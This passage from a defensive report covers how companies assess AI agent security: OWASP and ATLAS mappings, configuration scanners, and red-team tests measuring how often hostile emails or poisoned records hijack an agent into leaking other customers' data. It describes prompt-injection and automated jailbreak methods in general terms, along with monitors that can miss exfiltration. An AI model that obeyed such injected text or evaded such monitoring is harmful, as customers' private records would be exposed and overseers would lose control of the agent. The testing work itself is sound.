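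OWASP's lists overlap, as they do on the unpinned MCP server (C1), so the 51 entries represent fewer than 51 separate problems. Scarfone and colleagues advise mappers to record only the strongest direct relationships, because listing every weak one would make a table useless. Where mappers follow this advice, an empty cell may mean that a framework doesn't cover the risk or covers it only indirectly. A company that finds no control for a risk in the table should read the framework before concluding that the framework has none.

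With 51 entries and 25 frameworks, there are 1,275 combinations, and each framework may have dozens or hundreds of controls. Matching them takes a great deal of expert judgment, so it matters who checked the result. Scarfone and colleagues recommend that other experts review a sample at the start, to reduce individual bias and inconsistency, and that the mapper document the reason for every match. OWASP doesn't state on the crosswalk's page how many matches anyone has reviewed. Before a company relies on a row in an audit, it should look for a named reviewer and a reason, and check the match if either is missing.

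### What 52 attacks show about the match between ATLAS and OWASP

Another way to compare two frameworks is to apply one to cases from the other. Ogbanufe and Agrawal (2026), in *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks*, examined 52 ATLAS case studies against the OWASP Top 10 using directed content analysis, which sorts text into categories chosen in advance. They found "substantial but uneven alignment" and three kinds of gap.

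Some OWASP categories are underrepresented in ATLAS. Misinformation is probably one of them, because a model can mislead a customer without an attacker, while every ATLAS tactic involves one. A team that built its tests only from ATLAS cases could therefore neglect a risk that ranks near the top of OWASP's incident data.

The second kind concerns vulnerabilities specific to one modality (a type of input or output, such as text, images or sound). ATLAS also covers models that classify or forecast, so it can include an attack that fools a face-recognition camera. Such an attack does not fit naturally on a list for language-model applications. This gap matters little to the example company unless its agent starts accepting photographs or voice messages.

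The third is attackers' preparation, such as renting servers, which OWASP's categories don't cover. This omission matters little to a company securing its agent, because no setting could stop attackers from preparing. It matters more to investigators, because signs of preparation may help them link several attacks to one group.

The study is better evidence of how the frameworks fit together than of how often attacks happen, because MITRE's case studies include research demonstrations as well as real incidents. Sorting the case studies takes judgment, since one attack can belong under both Prompt Injection and Sensitive Information Disclosure.

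Ogbanufe and Agrawal most likely used OWASP's 2025 edition, since the new edition came out only in August 2026. The new edition extends prompt injection to images and audio, which may have narrowed the second gap.

### Errors of version and labelling

A correct crosswalk gives wrong matches if a tool combines it with a different edition of a list. *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications*, a page in AWS's collection of sample projects, matches OWASP's risks to settings and safeguards. It places MCP server pinning under "LLM03", titled Supply Chain, and gives no edition next to the code. The match is correct for the 2025 edition, but in the 2026 edition LLM03 is Excessive Agency.

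The table shows what would happen if a tool assigned 2025 codes to four of the example agent's checks and then printed the 2026 titles.

| Check | Result | 2025 code and title | Title printed from the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1: MCP server pinned | Fail | LLM03, Supply Chain | Excessive Agency |
| C3: access limited to one customer's record | Fail | LLM06, Excessive Agency | Unbounded Consumption |
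| C5: spending cap | Pass | LLM10, Unbounded Consumption | Improper Output Handling |
| C7: no secrets in the system prompt | Pass | LLM07, System Prompt Leakage | Misinformation |

All four headings would be wrong. Two would show the agent passing Improper Output Handling and Misinformation, although none of the eight checks tests either. A third would make the failure of C3 look like a spending problem. An engineer might then check the spending cap, find it in place and close the finding as a false alarm, leaving every customer record exposed.

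People make the same mistake by hand. Cyber Security News reported on the 2026 edition but labelled Unbounded Consumption LLM10, its number in the 2025 edition. Outdated software can also cause the mistake. Pkg Stats' *GenAI Security Crosswalk* describes a downloadable package that covers three source lists and 17 frameworks and uses the 2025 LLM list. The package is probably an earlier version of OWASP's crosswalk. A developer who installed it in the spring and never updated it would still be using the old numbers.

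Mappers also correct their own tables. Notes in the Secure Controls Framework mapping show that, until version 2026.1.1, it matched at least three NIST actions to the wrong control (AAT-24 instead of AAT-26), including the action on using benchmarks to measure bias. A tool that imported the table before the correction will keep the error until someone imports the table again. The safest practice is to store the identifier, title and edition together, and to have the software stop if the title doesn't match the official list.

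A usable row also has to specify the relationship. For the failure of C3, the example company could record three direct matches:

| Entry and version | Relationship to the fault | What the finding leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive Agency, LLM03:2026 | The fault contributes to this risk | How likely an attack is and how much harm it would do |
| Data from AI Services: AI Agent Tools, AML.T0085.001, ATLAS version 2026.07 | The fault lets an attacker use this technique to reach other customers' records | Whether anyone has used it |
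| Regular verification of security measures, MS-2.7-009, NIST AI 600-1 of July 2024 | Loosely related: C3 is one measure the company could verify | Whether the company verifies its measures regularly |

Once the company fixes the fault, a new scan can close the finding, but the team would still have to search the logs to learn whether anyone used the technique in the meantime.

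## Checking a deployed configuration automatically

A crosswalk can only label results that a check has already produced. A scanner produces these results for a deployed configuration by reading files and settings, without attacking the agent. It finds the agents and their files, reads the settings, decides which checks apply, evaluates each rule, stores the evidence, attaches framework labels and writes the report. A mistake in the first step is the hardest to notice, because the report shows no failures for an agent the scanner didn't find.

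### From files to findings

Scanners usually start from a folder and look for files with names that agent software typically uses, such as a list of MCP servers or a file of standing instructions. But some settings are stored elsewhere. The example agent's spending cap (C5) is probably in the company's account with the model's vendor, and the limits of its credential (C3) are in the customer database. The scanner needs permission to read both, or a person has to supply the values.

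The scanner then converts the settings into a common form, since one product may record "approval: required" and another "auto-send: off" for the same thing. If a setting such as approval is missing from the file, the product's default applies, so the scanner needs the default value for the version the company runs.

Each rule first decides whether it applies and then evaluates the settings. A rule for C4, human approval of outgoing mail, could look like this:

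```
tools = read the agent's list of tools
if the list is unreadable:                 return NOT ASSESSED
senders = tools that can send mail
if there are no senders:                   return NOT APPLICABLE
if approval is off for any sender:         return FAIL
if approval is unknown for any sender:     return NOT ASSESSED
return PASS
```

On the example agent, the rule finds one tool that sends mail, reads its approval setting as "off" and returns FAIL. It checks for a confirmed failure before an unknown value because one unsupervised mail tool is enough for a leak, whatever the settings of the others. A simpler rule, "if approval is off, fail; otherwise pass", would give the same result here, but it would also pass an agent whose settings it couldn't read.

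For every result, the scanner should store the file and line, the value it found, the time, and the versions of the rule and the configuration. A second person can then confirm a failure without repeating the scan. Passed checks need this evidence too, since an auditor may ask why C6 passed. For C2, the scanner should store only the location and a few characters of the plaintext credential, because a report that quotes all of it becomes another plaintext copy.

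Framework labels come last and are best kept in a table separate from the rules, so that when OWASP renumbers its list, the company only has to update the table.

### The eight checks under the 2026 OWASP list

The table gives each of the example agent's checks one label, based on the fault it tests for. C3 could also go under Sensitive Information Disclosure, because the fault leads to disclosure, but the report would then count C3 twice.

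| Entry | Checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01:2026 Prompt Injection | None | Not assessed |
| LLM02:2026 Sensitive Information Disclosure | C2 | Fail |
| LLM03:2026 Excessive Agency | C3, C4, C8 | C3 and C4 fail, C8 passes |
| LLM04:2026 Supply Chain | C1 | Fail |
| LLM05:2026 Data and Model Poisoning | None | Not assessed |
| LLM06:2026 Unbounded Consumption | C5 | Pass |
| LLM07:2026 Misinformation | None | Not assessed |
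| LLM08:2026 Hidden Context Exposure | C7 | Pass |
| LLM09:2026 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | None | Not applicable |
| LLM10:2026 Improper Output Handling | None | Not assessed |

C6, action logging, does not correspond to a single OWASP entry. Logs help investigators with any of the ten risks, so if a tool required a label for every check, the choice for C6 would be arbitrary.

The checks touch five of the ten OWASP entries (50% coverage). None covers prompt injection, which OWASP ranks first. A configuration scanner can rarely check for it well because the risk depends on how the model responds to text that nobody has seen yet. No setting, not even an active filter, makes a model immune to prompt injection.

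A scanner can do more about exposure to injection. The University of Southern California's *agent-audit* scanner includes "taint-style" analysis, which follows data through a program to find risky paths. It might warn that text from a stranger's email can influence a call to the mail tool. Even if it found no such path, the model could still obey hostile text and give a customer a false answer.

Settings that limit the damage from an injection, such as C3 and C4, are already classified under Excessive Agency. A vendor could also label C4 as LLM01, arguing that approval can stop the last step of an attack. That would raise coverage to 60% without adding any new check.

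The scorecard must show the four unassessed entries as unassessed. Suppose the company's dashboard colours an entry red if it has a failed check and green otherwise. Seven of the ten entries would be green, including prompt injection, although only two of the seven have passed a check. A manager would reasonably conclude that the agent resists hostile emails, even though nobody has tested it with one. Removing C1 from the tool would also turn Supply Chain green, so the scorecard would look better because the tool checked less.

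### HackMyAgent

HackMyAgent is an open-source scanner from the OpenA2A project that developers run in a project folder. OpenA2A's *HackMyAgent*, documentation from April 2026, advertises 204 checks in 60 categories, but a table on the page lists only 175 checks in 35 categories. A week later, the project's main page, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *opena2a* (2026), gave 238 checks. Snyk's *hackmyagent*, which tracks the software's releases, lists ten versions between 28 July and 20 August 2026, ending with 0.32.0. Because releases are so frequent, a company should record the scanner's version with every scan. Otherwise it can't tell whether a new finding comes from a change to the agent or from a new check.

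The scanner reads source code, credential files, MCP configurations, system prompts and skills (packages of instructions and code that extend an agent). Some checks look for fixed patterns, such as the typical form of a secret key. Others look for MCP servers that accept connections from any network, tools that can access the whole disk, missing request limits, and gaps in logging.

A further 28 checks are "semantic". For these, the scanner converts each file into a structured summary of what the file lets an agent do and what restrictions it declares. The checks then search the summary for contradictions, such as a skill that can use the network without declaring it. A small language model also classifies suspicious files. According to OpenA2A's *NanoMind security classifier*, this model flags too much by design and its output "is not a verdict", so a larger model reviews the output before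 users see any finding. Users who need the same answer on every run can switch off the semantic analysis.

Each finding has an identifier, a severity and a short description. For instance, MCP-003 is a high-severity finding about an MCP server open to every network. The scanner can write its results in formats that other software imports, and it ends with a numeric code that an automated build process can act on:

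| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | No critical or high-severity issues |
| 1 | At least one critical or high-severity issue |
| 2 | Incomplete scan, because part of the scanner failed |
| 3 | Someone may have tampered with the scanner itself |

The separate code for an incomplete scan is good design, because a crashed check can't pass as a clean result. A project with twelve medium-severity findings still gets code 0, even though that code's official name is "Clean". The user can also tell the scanner to ignore particular checks, which the company's scorecard should then mark as not assessed.

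HackMyAgent would probably catch the example agent's plaintext credential (C2). An off-the-shelf scan is most likely to miss C3, the agent's most serious failure. The scanner has checks for tool permissions, but a general-purpose scanner doesn't include this company's own rule that a support agent may open only the record of the customer on the ticket. The company would have to write that check itself, and OpenA2A provides a way to add custom checks.

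### The makers' test of their own scanner

*OASB* (2026), a collection of benchmarks from OpenA2A, reports error rates for three versions of OpenA2A's own scanner. OpenA2A tested them on 4,245 labelled samples: 270 malicious, 3,881 benign and 94 edge cases, such as security tools that look dangerous for good reasons. The collection also includes a suite of 222 attack scenarios for products that monitor agents. The table shows OpenA2A's percentages and the counts calculated from them. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are malicious, excluding edge cases.

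| Version | Malicious samples caught | Benign samples flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns only | 138 of 270 (51.1%) | 1 of 3,881 (0.03%) | 99.3% |
| Model only | 243 of 270 (90.0%) | 32 of 3,881 (0.82%) | 88.4% |
| Full scanner | 270 of 270 (100%) | 124 of 3,881 (3.20%) | 68.5% |

The fixed patterns almost never raise a false alarm, but they miss nearly half of the malicious samples. The full scanner misses none but flags 124 benign samples. Judging by the total number of flags, it also flags more than 40 of the 94 edge cases, and some of those flags may be correct.

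When malicious files are rare, even a false-positive rate of 3.2% can make most alarms false. If a company scanned 1,000 skills, ten of them malicious, the full scanner would at these rates flag all ten and about 32 of the 990 benign ones, so only 24% of its alarms would be real. An early April copy of the documentation on Pkg Stats' *hackmyagent* claimed "near-zero false positives". By mid-April OpenA2A had changed this to a low rate "on attack-focused inputs", which is closer to the evidence.

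The perfect detection rate deserves more suspicion. OpenA2A built the scanner, chose the samples and published the results. It took some of the malicious samples from its own attack collection and from a deliberately vulnerable agent it also maintains, and a scanner should do well on attacks its makers had access to. Even so, in a separate comparison on 70 scenarios from that agent, the scanner detected only 61 (87.1%). The published table includes no competing product, so it can't show whether HackMyAgent is better than the alternatives.

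Results from other groups suggest that a single scanner's verdict on a skill is weak evidence. *ClawHub Security Signals* compares three scanners on the same skills from a public registry. Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9% were flagged by only one. Tencent Zhuque Lab (2026), which released its own benchmark for skill scanners with researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, describes the same trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks. It also found that the verdicts of scanners built on language models change when the underlying model changes. A scanner's vendor could therefore alter a company's results by replacing the model, even if the rules and the agent stayed the same.

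These tests measure whether a scanner can recognise a malicious file. The company's files are badly configured but not malicious, so none of the tests measures how well a scanner finds the example agent's faults. Measuring errors on configuration checks would require collecting real configurations, having experts decide which settings are faulty, and comparing the scanner's results with their decisions.

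### Rules compiled from MITRE ATLAS

HackMyAgent mostly reports separate faults. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) instead combines evidence about controls into a rating for each ATLAS technique. The framework is meant to give the same result when two people apply the same policy to the same evidence.

A human assessor reads engineering records, such as configuration files, lists of software components, scan reports and documentation, and rates each of the framework's 62 controls from 0 to 3. The framework describes each level. For version pinning, 0 means that versions can change freely, 1 that some are pinned, 2 that they are pinned but not verified, and 3 that they are pinned and verified. The example company's MCP server (C1) would get a 0.

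Software does the rest, following a written policy. Because the mitigations in ATLAS are too general to look up in a file, the policy's author links every mitigation $m$ to a set of mandatory controls $A_m$ and a set of compensating controls $B_m$, which can stand in for one another. If $s_c$ is the rating of control $c$, the strength of the mitigation is

$$\mu_m = \min\left(\min_{c \in A_m} s_c,\; \max_{c \in B_m} s_c\right)$$

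The weakest mandatory control limits the result, while only the strongest compensating control counts. The author also divides the mitigations for each technique into core and optional ones. The software then rates how feasible the technique is, using the first row that fits:

| Feasibility | Condition |
|---|---|
| 3 (highest) | At least one core mitigation has strength 0 |
| 2 | At least one core mitigation has strength 1, or an optional one has 0 |
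| 1 | At least one core mitigation has strength 2, or an optional one has 1 |
| 0 (lowest) | All core mitigations have strength 3 and all optional ones at least 2 |

The system's owner separately rates how much harm each technique would do, on a scale from 0 to 3. Feasibility is not a probability, and the framework does not estimate how often attacks happen.

In an invented policy for the example agent, restricted record access (C3) is the core mitigation for the technique of sending data out through an agent's tools, and approval of outgoing mail (C4) is an optional one. Both fail, so each has strength 0 and the technique's feasibility is 3. If the company fully repairs C3, feasibility falls to 2, and repairing C4 as well lowers it to 0.

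The middle rating of 2 out of 3 looks too high for that threat, because the repair of C3 already prevents an attacker from reaching other customers' records. The fault may be in the policy, which the software applied correctly.

### What the formal verification proves

Huang and colleagues verified their rules with an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. They had it look for ratings that would break any of four properties:

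- every result stays between 0 and 3
- every possible combination of ratings produces a result
- the software always chooses the highest feasibility level whose condition is met
- improving a control never makes a technique look more feasible

The solver found no counterexample to any of the 302 statements it checked. For rules of this kind, this check is much stronger than ordinary testing because it covers every combination of ratings. A company that improves a control can be sure that this software won't give it a worse result.

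The proof doesn't show that the policy's author linked the right controls to the right mitigations. One experiment in the paper made every linked control mandatory. All 54 techniques then had the highest feasibility in all five projects studied, and strengthening eight controls changed nothing. That policy also satisfies the four properties, since a rating that never changes stays in range and never gets worse, but it can't distinguish a strong project from a weak one.

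More worryingly, the formula assigns the maximum strength, 3, to any mitigation that has no mandatory or compensating controls. If an author forgot to link a mitigation to any control, every project would get full marks for it, and the solver would not detect the error. The rule is formally verified, but it still repeats the earlier problem of showing "not assessed" as "passed".

To test whether the rules are right, researchers could attack systems with high and low ratings and see whether techniques rated less feasible fail more often. Huang and colleagues did not do this. They assessed five open-source projects, none of which is an agent. Three of them (KServe, vLLM and TorchServe) run models for other software. The other two are Ultralytics, an image-recognition library, and a small example that classifies cassava leaves. They used only 15 of the 62 controls, because a public code repository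 rarely contains evidence for the rest.

In the main experiment, the researchers raised up to eight of the ratings to 3 without changing the software. The number of techniques with the lowest feasibility rose to nine in every project, from two in KServe and none in the others. However, the proof had already ruled out any movement in the other direction. At least 19 techniques kept the highest rating in each project. In a second experiment, the researchers added an automatic component list and an automatic code scan to copies of KServe and vLLM, and one technique in each project moved from 1 to 0. This shows that the ratings respond to real engineering work, but not that the new versions were harder to break into.

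The ratings depend more on the assessor than the word "deterministic" suggests. When a second assessor rated two of the projects, the two assessors agreed exactly on 18 of 30 ratings (60%). All but one of the disagreements were by a single level, which Huang and colleagues find reassuring. But a single level can matter a great deal when one of the ratings is 0, because one 0 on a mandatory control of a core mitigation gives a technique the highest feasibility. Seven of the 12 disagreements were about whether a control deserved a 0 or something higher.

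The results also show the danger of treating "not applicable" as a failure. Five of the 15 controls did not apply to Ultralytics. On the other ten, its ratings were at least as good as TorchServe's, yet it had 42 techniques with the highest feasibility, compared with 30 for TorchServe. Better controls can't produce worse results under these rules, so the most likely explanation is that the software counted the inapplicable controls as missing.

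### Declared and effective settings

A declared setting is the value in a file or document, while an effective setting is what the agent can do when it runs. Huang and colleagues used a project's README file, security policy and documentation to rate most of their controls on access to its interfaces. Those sources record what the developers intended, and a deployment may differ.

Permissions are a common reason for the difference, because an account can inherit them from somewhere the scanner didn't check. Suppose the example company repairs C3 by adding a line to the MCP server's settings that limits lookups to the customer on the ticket. If the server doesn't enforce that line, and its database account belongs to a staff group that can read every record, the agent can still read them all. Credentials can also gain permissions after they are issued. HackMyAgent checks for this "scope drift",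 for example in a Google Maps key that also gives access to Google's Gemini models.

Agents can also inherit settings from a project. Maher (2026), in *The one about AI guardrails, container escapes, and supply-chain trust*, reports research by the monitoring company Datadog that found a project's MCP configuration can influence Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, before the user types a first prompt. A scanner that read only the engineer's personal settings would miss whatever the project adds. It needs to work out the final combination of settings, using the same order of priority as the agent.

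Tools may change after the company has approved them. Pinning a version (C1) prevents changes to the code that the company installs on its own machines, but a vendor that runs an MCP server remotely can change the server's behaviour at any time. The company can store a fingerprint of each tool's description and inputs when it approves the tool, and block the tool if the fingerprint changes. Similarly, OpenA2A offers a command that signs and verifies MCP configurations. Neither method detects a server that starts copying records elsewhere without changing its tools' descriptions or inputs.

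The scanner is itself a tool that can change. In May 2026, ClawHub's automated review *OpenA2A Security* (2026) examined a skill that lets an agent run HackMyAgent. It found that the skill runs an unpinned version of the scanner on files that may contain credentials, while making strong claims that no data will leave the machine. The review recommends pinning the version and not relying on the claim alone. It found no theft, but it didn't run the skill, so its evidence also covers only declared behaviour. Even so, a company that fails its agent on C1 shouldn't give an unpinned scanner access to its keys.

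Other controls exist but nothing enforces them. A spending cap may only send a warning when the agent reaches it. An approval step may release a message automatically if no employee responds within an hour. In both cases the setting is on, so a rule that checks only whether it is on returns a pass.

Small, harmless tests can confirm the effective setting for most of the example agent's checks:

| Check | Declared evidence | Effective evidence |
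|---|---|---|
| C1: MCP server pinned | A version number in the configuration | The running code matches the version that the company reviewed |
| C3: access limited to one customer | A limit in the server's settings | The server refuses a request for a second test customer's record |
| C4: approval of outgoing mail | Approval is switched on | A test reply stays unsent until an employee approves it |
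| C5: spending cap | A cap in the vendor account | A test agent with a very low cap stops when it reaches it |
| C6: action logging | Logging is switched on | A test lookup appears in the log with the time, tool and record |

For the C3 test, the tester sends the request straight to the server, bypassing the model, so the result doesn't depend on how a model happens to respond. If the scanner has read only the settings file, its report should mark the pass "declared" so that the security team knows which of these tests it still has to run.

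## Testing an agent with simulated attacks

A configuration scan leaves Prompt Injection (LLM01:2026) unassessed because no setting shows how a model will respond to a hostile email. Testing this requires sending the model such an email. A simulated attack also exercises the whole deployment, including the model, the MCP server, the credential and the approval step, so it can reveal that a control that looked correct in the settings file has no effect.

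A simulated attack needs repeated trials because a model may ignore a hostile email nine times and obey it the tenth. A settings check is more predictable. If the MCP server refuses a request for another customer's record today, it will refuse the same request tomorrow unless someone changes the server. A useful result for a simulated attack therefore includes both how often the attack succeeded and the number of trials.

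### One trial

In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the basic unit of testing is a hijacking scenario, which pairs a legitimate task with a malicious one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

To try this on the example agent, a tester would set up a copy with invented customers and a mail tool that delivers only to a test mailbox. One trial could then run as follows:

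1. The task: a test customer emails to ask when an order will arrive.
2. The hostile content: the same email contains text meant to make the agent include a second customer's record in its reply.
3. The run: the agent reads the ticket, calls its tools and replies, while the tester saves every tool call.
4. The judgement: the tester records whether the reply answered the question, and separately whether any of the second customer's data left the system.

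Both judgements are necessary because an agent that never answers email has an attack success rate of 0%. The tester should also run the task without the hostile text. If the agent still gets the delivery date wrong, the attack didn't cause the error.

What stopped a failed attack also matters. AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), a draft from an industry body for security testing, asks testers to record a model's refusal separately from detection or prevention by a security product. The same separation is useful here, since an attack might fail because the model ignored the hostile text, the server refused the record, or an employee caught the reply. If only the model stopped the attack, the company could lose its protection the next time it changes models.

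### AgentThreatBench

The UK AI Security Institute maintains Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests for AI models. The collection includes *AgentThreatBench*, which turns part of the OWASP agentic list into three tasks that a developer can run against a chosen model. The sample counts in the table include some harmless cases for comparison.

| Task | OWASP entry | Samples | Condition for useful work | Condition for security |
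|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory Poison: answer questions from a memory store that contains hostile entries | ASI06 | 10 | The answer contains the expected fact | The answer does not contain the attack's marker |
| Autonomy Hijack: sort and summarise an inbox | ASI01 | 6 | The agent sorts every email and drafts a summary | No attacker text appears in the output, and no hostile email is marked important |
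| Data Exfiltration: handle a customer-support ticket | ASI01 | 8 | The agent resolves the right customer's ticket, in at least ten characters | No sensitive field goes to an unauthorised recipient |

Inspect Evals scores security and usefulness separately, giving the agent a 1 or a 0 on each. An agent with high security and low usefulness is refusing legitimate work.

The third task is close to the example agent's job and includes tools for looking up a customer, sending a message and resolving a ticket. However, the hostile text is in the customer record that the lookup tool returns, not in the incoming email. That route is also realistic, but the company would still have to write its own test for attacks that arrive by email.

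These conditions are mechanical, so two testers looking at the same run will reach the same verdict. They are also crude, since a short non-answer could meet the ten-character minimum, and an agent that quoted a poisoned memory's marker to warn the user about it would fail on security.

Inspect Evals publishes no model results on the benchmark's page, so there is no score to compare with. It states that the three tasks cover two of the ten agentic entries. The eight they omit include Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03), the entry for the example agent's overly broad credential.

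### OASB's 222 scenarios

According to OpenA2A, the 222 attack scenarios in OASB evaluate "security products, not agents". These products monitor a running agent and raise an alarm or stop it. Each basic test feeds the product a single event, such as a program opening a credential file or contacting a suspicious address, and checks whether the product reports it correctly. Where the product would use a language model for a second check, a stand-in for the model can supply fixed responses.

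A perfect score would show the example company that the product recognises these events, but not whether the agent obeys a hostile email. Forty of the tests cover the scanning of prompts, tool calls and messages between agents, but they too measure the scanner rather than the agent. The product might also raise no alert while a record is stolen, because the agent would be using its usual lookup and mail tools in the usual way.

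OpenA2A reported in March 2026 that all 222 tests passed, but its documentation lists gaps in its own reference product, such as not detecting unusual rates of connection. Unless that list is out of date, some tests pass even though the product has missed something, so the meaning of a pass needs checking. One of the ATLAS labels is also wrong. OASB lists AML.TA0006 among the ten techniques it claims to cover, but that is MITRE's identifier for the tactic Persistence.

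### Function calling against MCP

Gasmi and colleagues compared function calling with MCP by attacking agents of both kinds. Attacks succeeded less often against MCP overall, and the experiment was unusually careful in some respects. Both kinds of agent had the same models, equivalent tools and default settings. The researchers ran every scenario three times and hid from the judge which kind of agent had produced each response. Single attacks made up 40% of the scenarios, combinations of techniques 30%, and chains of attacks 30%.

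| Type of attack | Success with function calling | Success with MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed at the surrounding software | 87.98% | 57% |
| Aimed at the model | 59% | 68.28% |
| Single technique | 56% in one section, 45.3% in another | 60% in one section, 38.7% in another |
| Combined techniques | 70% | 51.32% |

The two sets of figures for single attacks give conflicting results on which design is safer, and the paper doesn't explain why. The first two rows are more informative. Attacks on the surrounding software include altering the inputs of a tool call or adding an unauthorised tool, which a stranger with only an email address can't do directly. MCP did worse on attacks on the model, which include indirect prompt injection. If the example company chose MCP for its lower overall rate, it would be relying on protection against attackers it is less likely to meet.

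The results for chained attacks are odd too. Gasmi and colleagues define the success of a chain with $k$ steps as a product:

$$P(\text{chain}) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(\text{step } i \mid \text{all earlier steps succeeded})$$

No factor can exceed 1, so adding a step can't make a chain more likely to succeed. Yet the reported success rate for function calling on Microsoft's Azure rose from 35% for one step to 95% for five. The longer chains must have started with different attacks, or "success" must have meant something different for them. The high rates may well be accurate, but they don't show that lengthening an attack makes it more effective.

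### When a model is the judge

Because there were 3,250 transcripts to review, Gasmi and colleagues used the model DeepSeek-R1 as a judge and had human experts check 300 cases. The model and the experts had a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. This is good agreement, and studies commonly don't report it.

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026), from the security company Dreadnode, describes a system that automates nearly the whole process. An operator states a goal in ordinary language, and an agent selects from more than 45 attack strategies and 450 ways of rewriting a request, then writes and runs the test program. In a typical strategy, one model proposes an attack, the target responds, a judge scores the response from 0 to 1, and the first model revises its attempt, which makes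 the attacks adaptive.

The system ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout model in about three hours, covering 68 goals. Dheekonda and colleagues report a success rate of about 85%, but they classify only 401 attacks (59.5%) as full jailbreaks, meaning that the model produced the content it should have refused. They classify another 20 as partial successes and 253 as refusals.

The gap seems to come from a low threshold. The system counted 573 findings, or 85% of 674, of which 152 scored between 0.3 and 0.5. The other 421 scored at least 0.5, and the full and partial successes also total 421. So the headline 85% almost certainly includes 152 responses that the same table calls refusals.

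Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that model judges can hallucinate, exaggerate severity and misclassify responses. For example, a judge may score an answer full of safety disclaimers as a complete jailbreak when the model complied only in part. Their system lets a person change a finding's classification or severity and record the reason, then recalculates the totals. They don't report how often anyone did this in the case study, or the judge's error rate. Kimi K2 both wrote the attacks and judged them, so any blind spot would have affected both steps.

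Human review works best on a random sample of all trials. Reviewers who read only the findings can remove false alarms, but they will miss any successful attack that the judge labeled a refusal. For the example agent, the tester can avoid much of this problem by putting a unique invented phrase in every test record and searching the outgoing mail for those phrases. The search would miss a record the agent had paraphrased or translated, so someone should still read a sample.

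### NIST's hijacking tests of January 2025

The choice of attacks can matter more than the judge. In January 2025, CAISI published tests of an agent running on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo. The strongest attack already in that suite succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the tasks in a simulated workplace to develop new attacks for this model. On the tasks they had held back, the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

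The new attacks also worked in three environments the testers hadn't designed them for (travel, Slack and banking), so an attacker may not need to know much about a company's setup. The model is two years old, so its percentages are only of historical interest. But the jump from 11% to 81% is still a reason to ask whether any reported rate comes from attacks written for the system under test.

CAISI also broke down the average success rate of five malicious tasks, which was 57%. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom, and some had success rates far above the average while others were far below it. A scorecard that reports only the average could improve just because the agent had become better at refusing to send harmless emails.

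### Injection rates in 2026

Developers now publish much lower attack success rates for their best models, mostly in system cards, the testing reports that accompany new models. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the July system card for Claude Opus 5. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5, 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and 43.9% against Luna, another GPT-5.6 variant.

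Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model performed similarly to Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card. But Opus 5.5 also refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models that Anthropic evaluated as agents. A model's resistance to prompt injection therefore doesn't imply that it will refuse harmful requests from its user.

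By December, Gray Swan was publishing its own comparison of models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives the probability of compromise across 15 different attacks as 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The choice of model can evidently change the risk a great deal.

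These low figures probably don't measure fully adaptive attacks. Gray Swan built its benchmark from attacks that people devised in a competition, and keeps part of the collection secret. The contestants adapted their attacks to the models they faced, but when a developer later runs the collection against a new model, nobody revises the attacks in response to that model's defences. Gray Swan plans to refresh the collection every quarter, which helps.

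CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 participants, adapting their attacks as they went, made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models and found at least one successful attack on each. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often transferred to weaker ones, but not the other way round. A collection of older attacks may therefore understate the danger to a newer, stronger model.

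System cards are also hard to compare. In spring 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported results for repeated attempts in several settings for Opus 4.8, while OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on known attacks in one setting and gave a single score. Google published no injection benchmark for Gemini 3.x.

An attack's success rate can depend as much on the setting as on the model. An earlier VentureBeat article describes tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in which all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical desktop without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. With safeguards on, the 200-attempt figure was still 57.1%. None of these tests used an email-support agent with the example company's prompt and tools, so the company can use published rates to shortlist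 a model but has to measure the rate for its own agent.

### What 50 failed attacks prove

Suppose the company repairs its agent, sends it 50 hostile emails and sees no leak. If each email has the same probability $p$ of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance of 50 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{50}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{50} = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058$$

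The result is therefore consistent with a true success rate of up to about 6%. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. If the true rate were 1%, all 50 trials would be clean about 61% of the time, so an agent with a real weakness could easily pass. To push the upper bound below 1%, the company would need 299 trials without a leak.

An attacker benefits from the same arithmetic. With a 1% chance per email and 100 independent tries, the probability of at least one success is

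$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

Sending 100 emails costs almost nothing, so a rate that looks excellent on a scorecard can still mean a probable breach.

However, real attempts are rarely independent. The table compares measured results with those expected if attempts were independent, based on the success rate of one attempt. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the others come from the tests already described.

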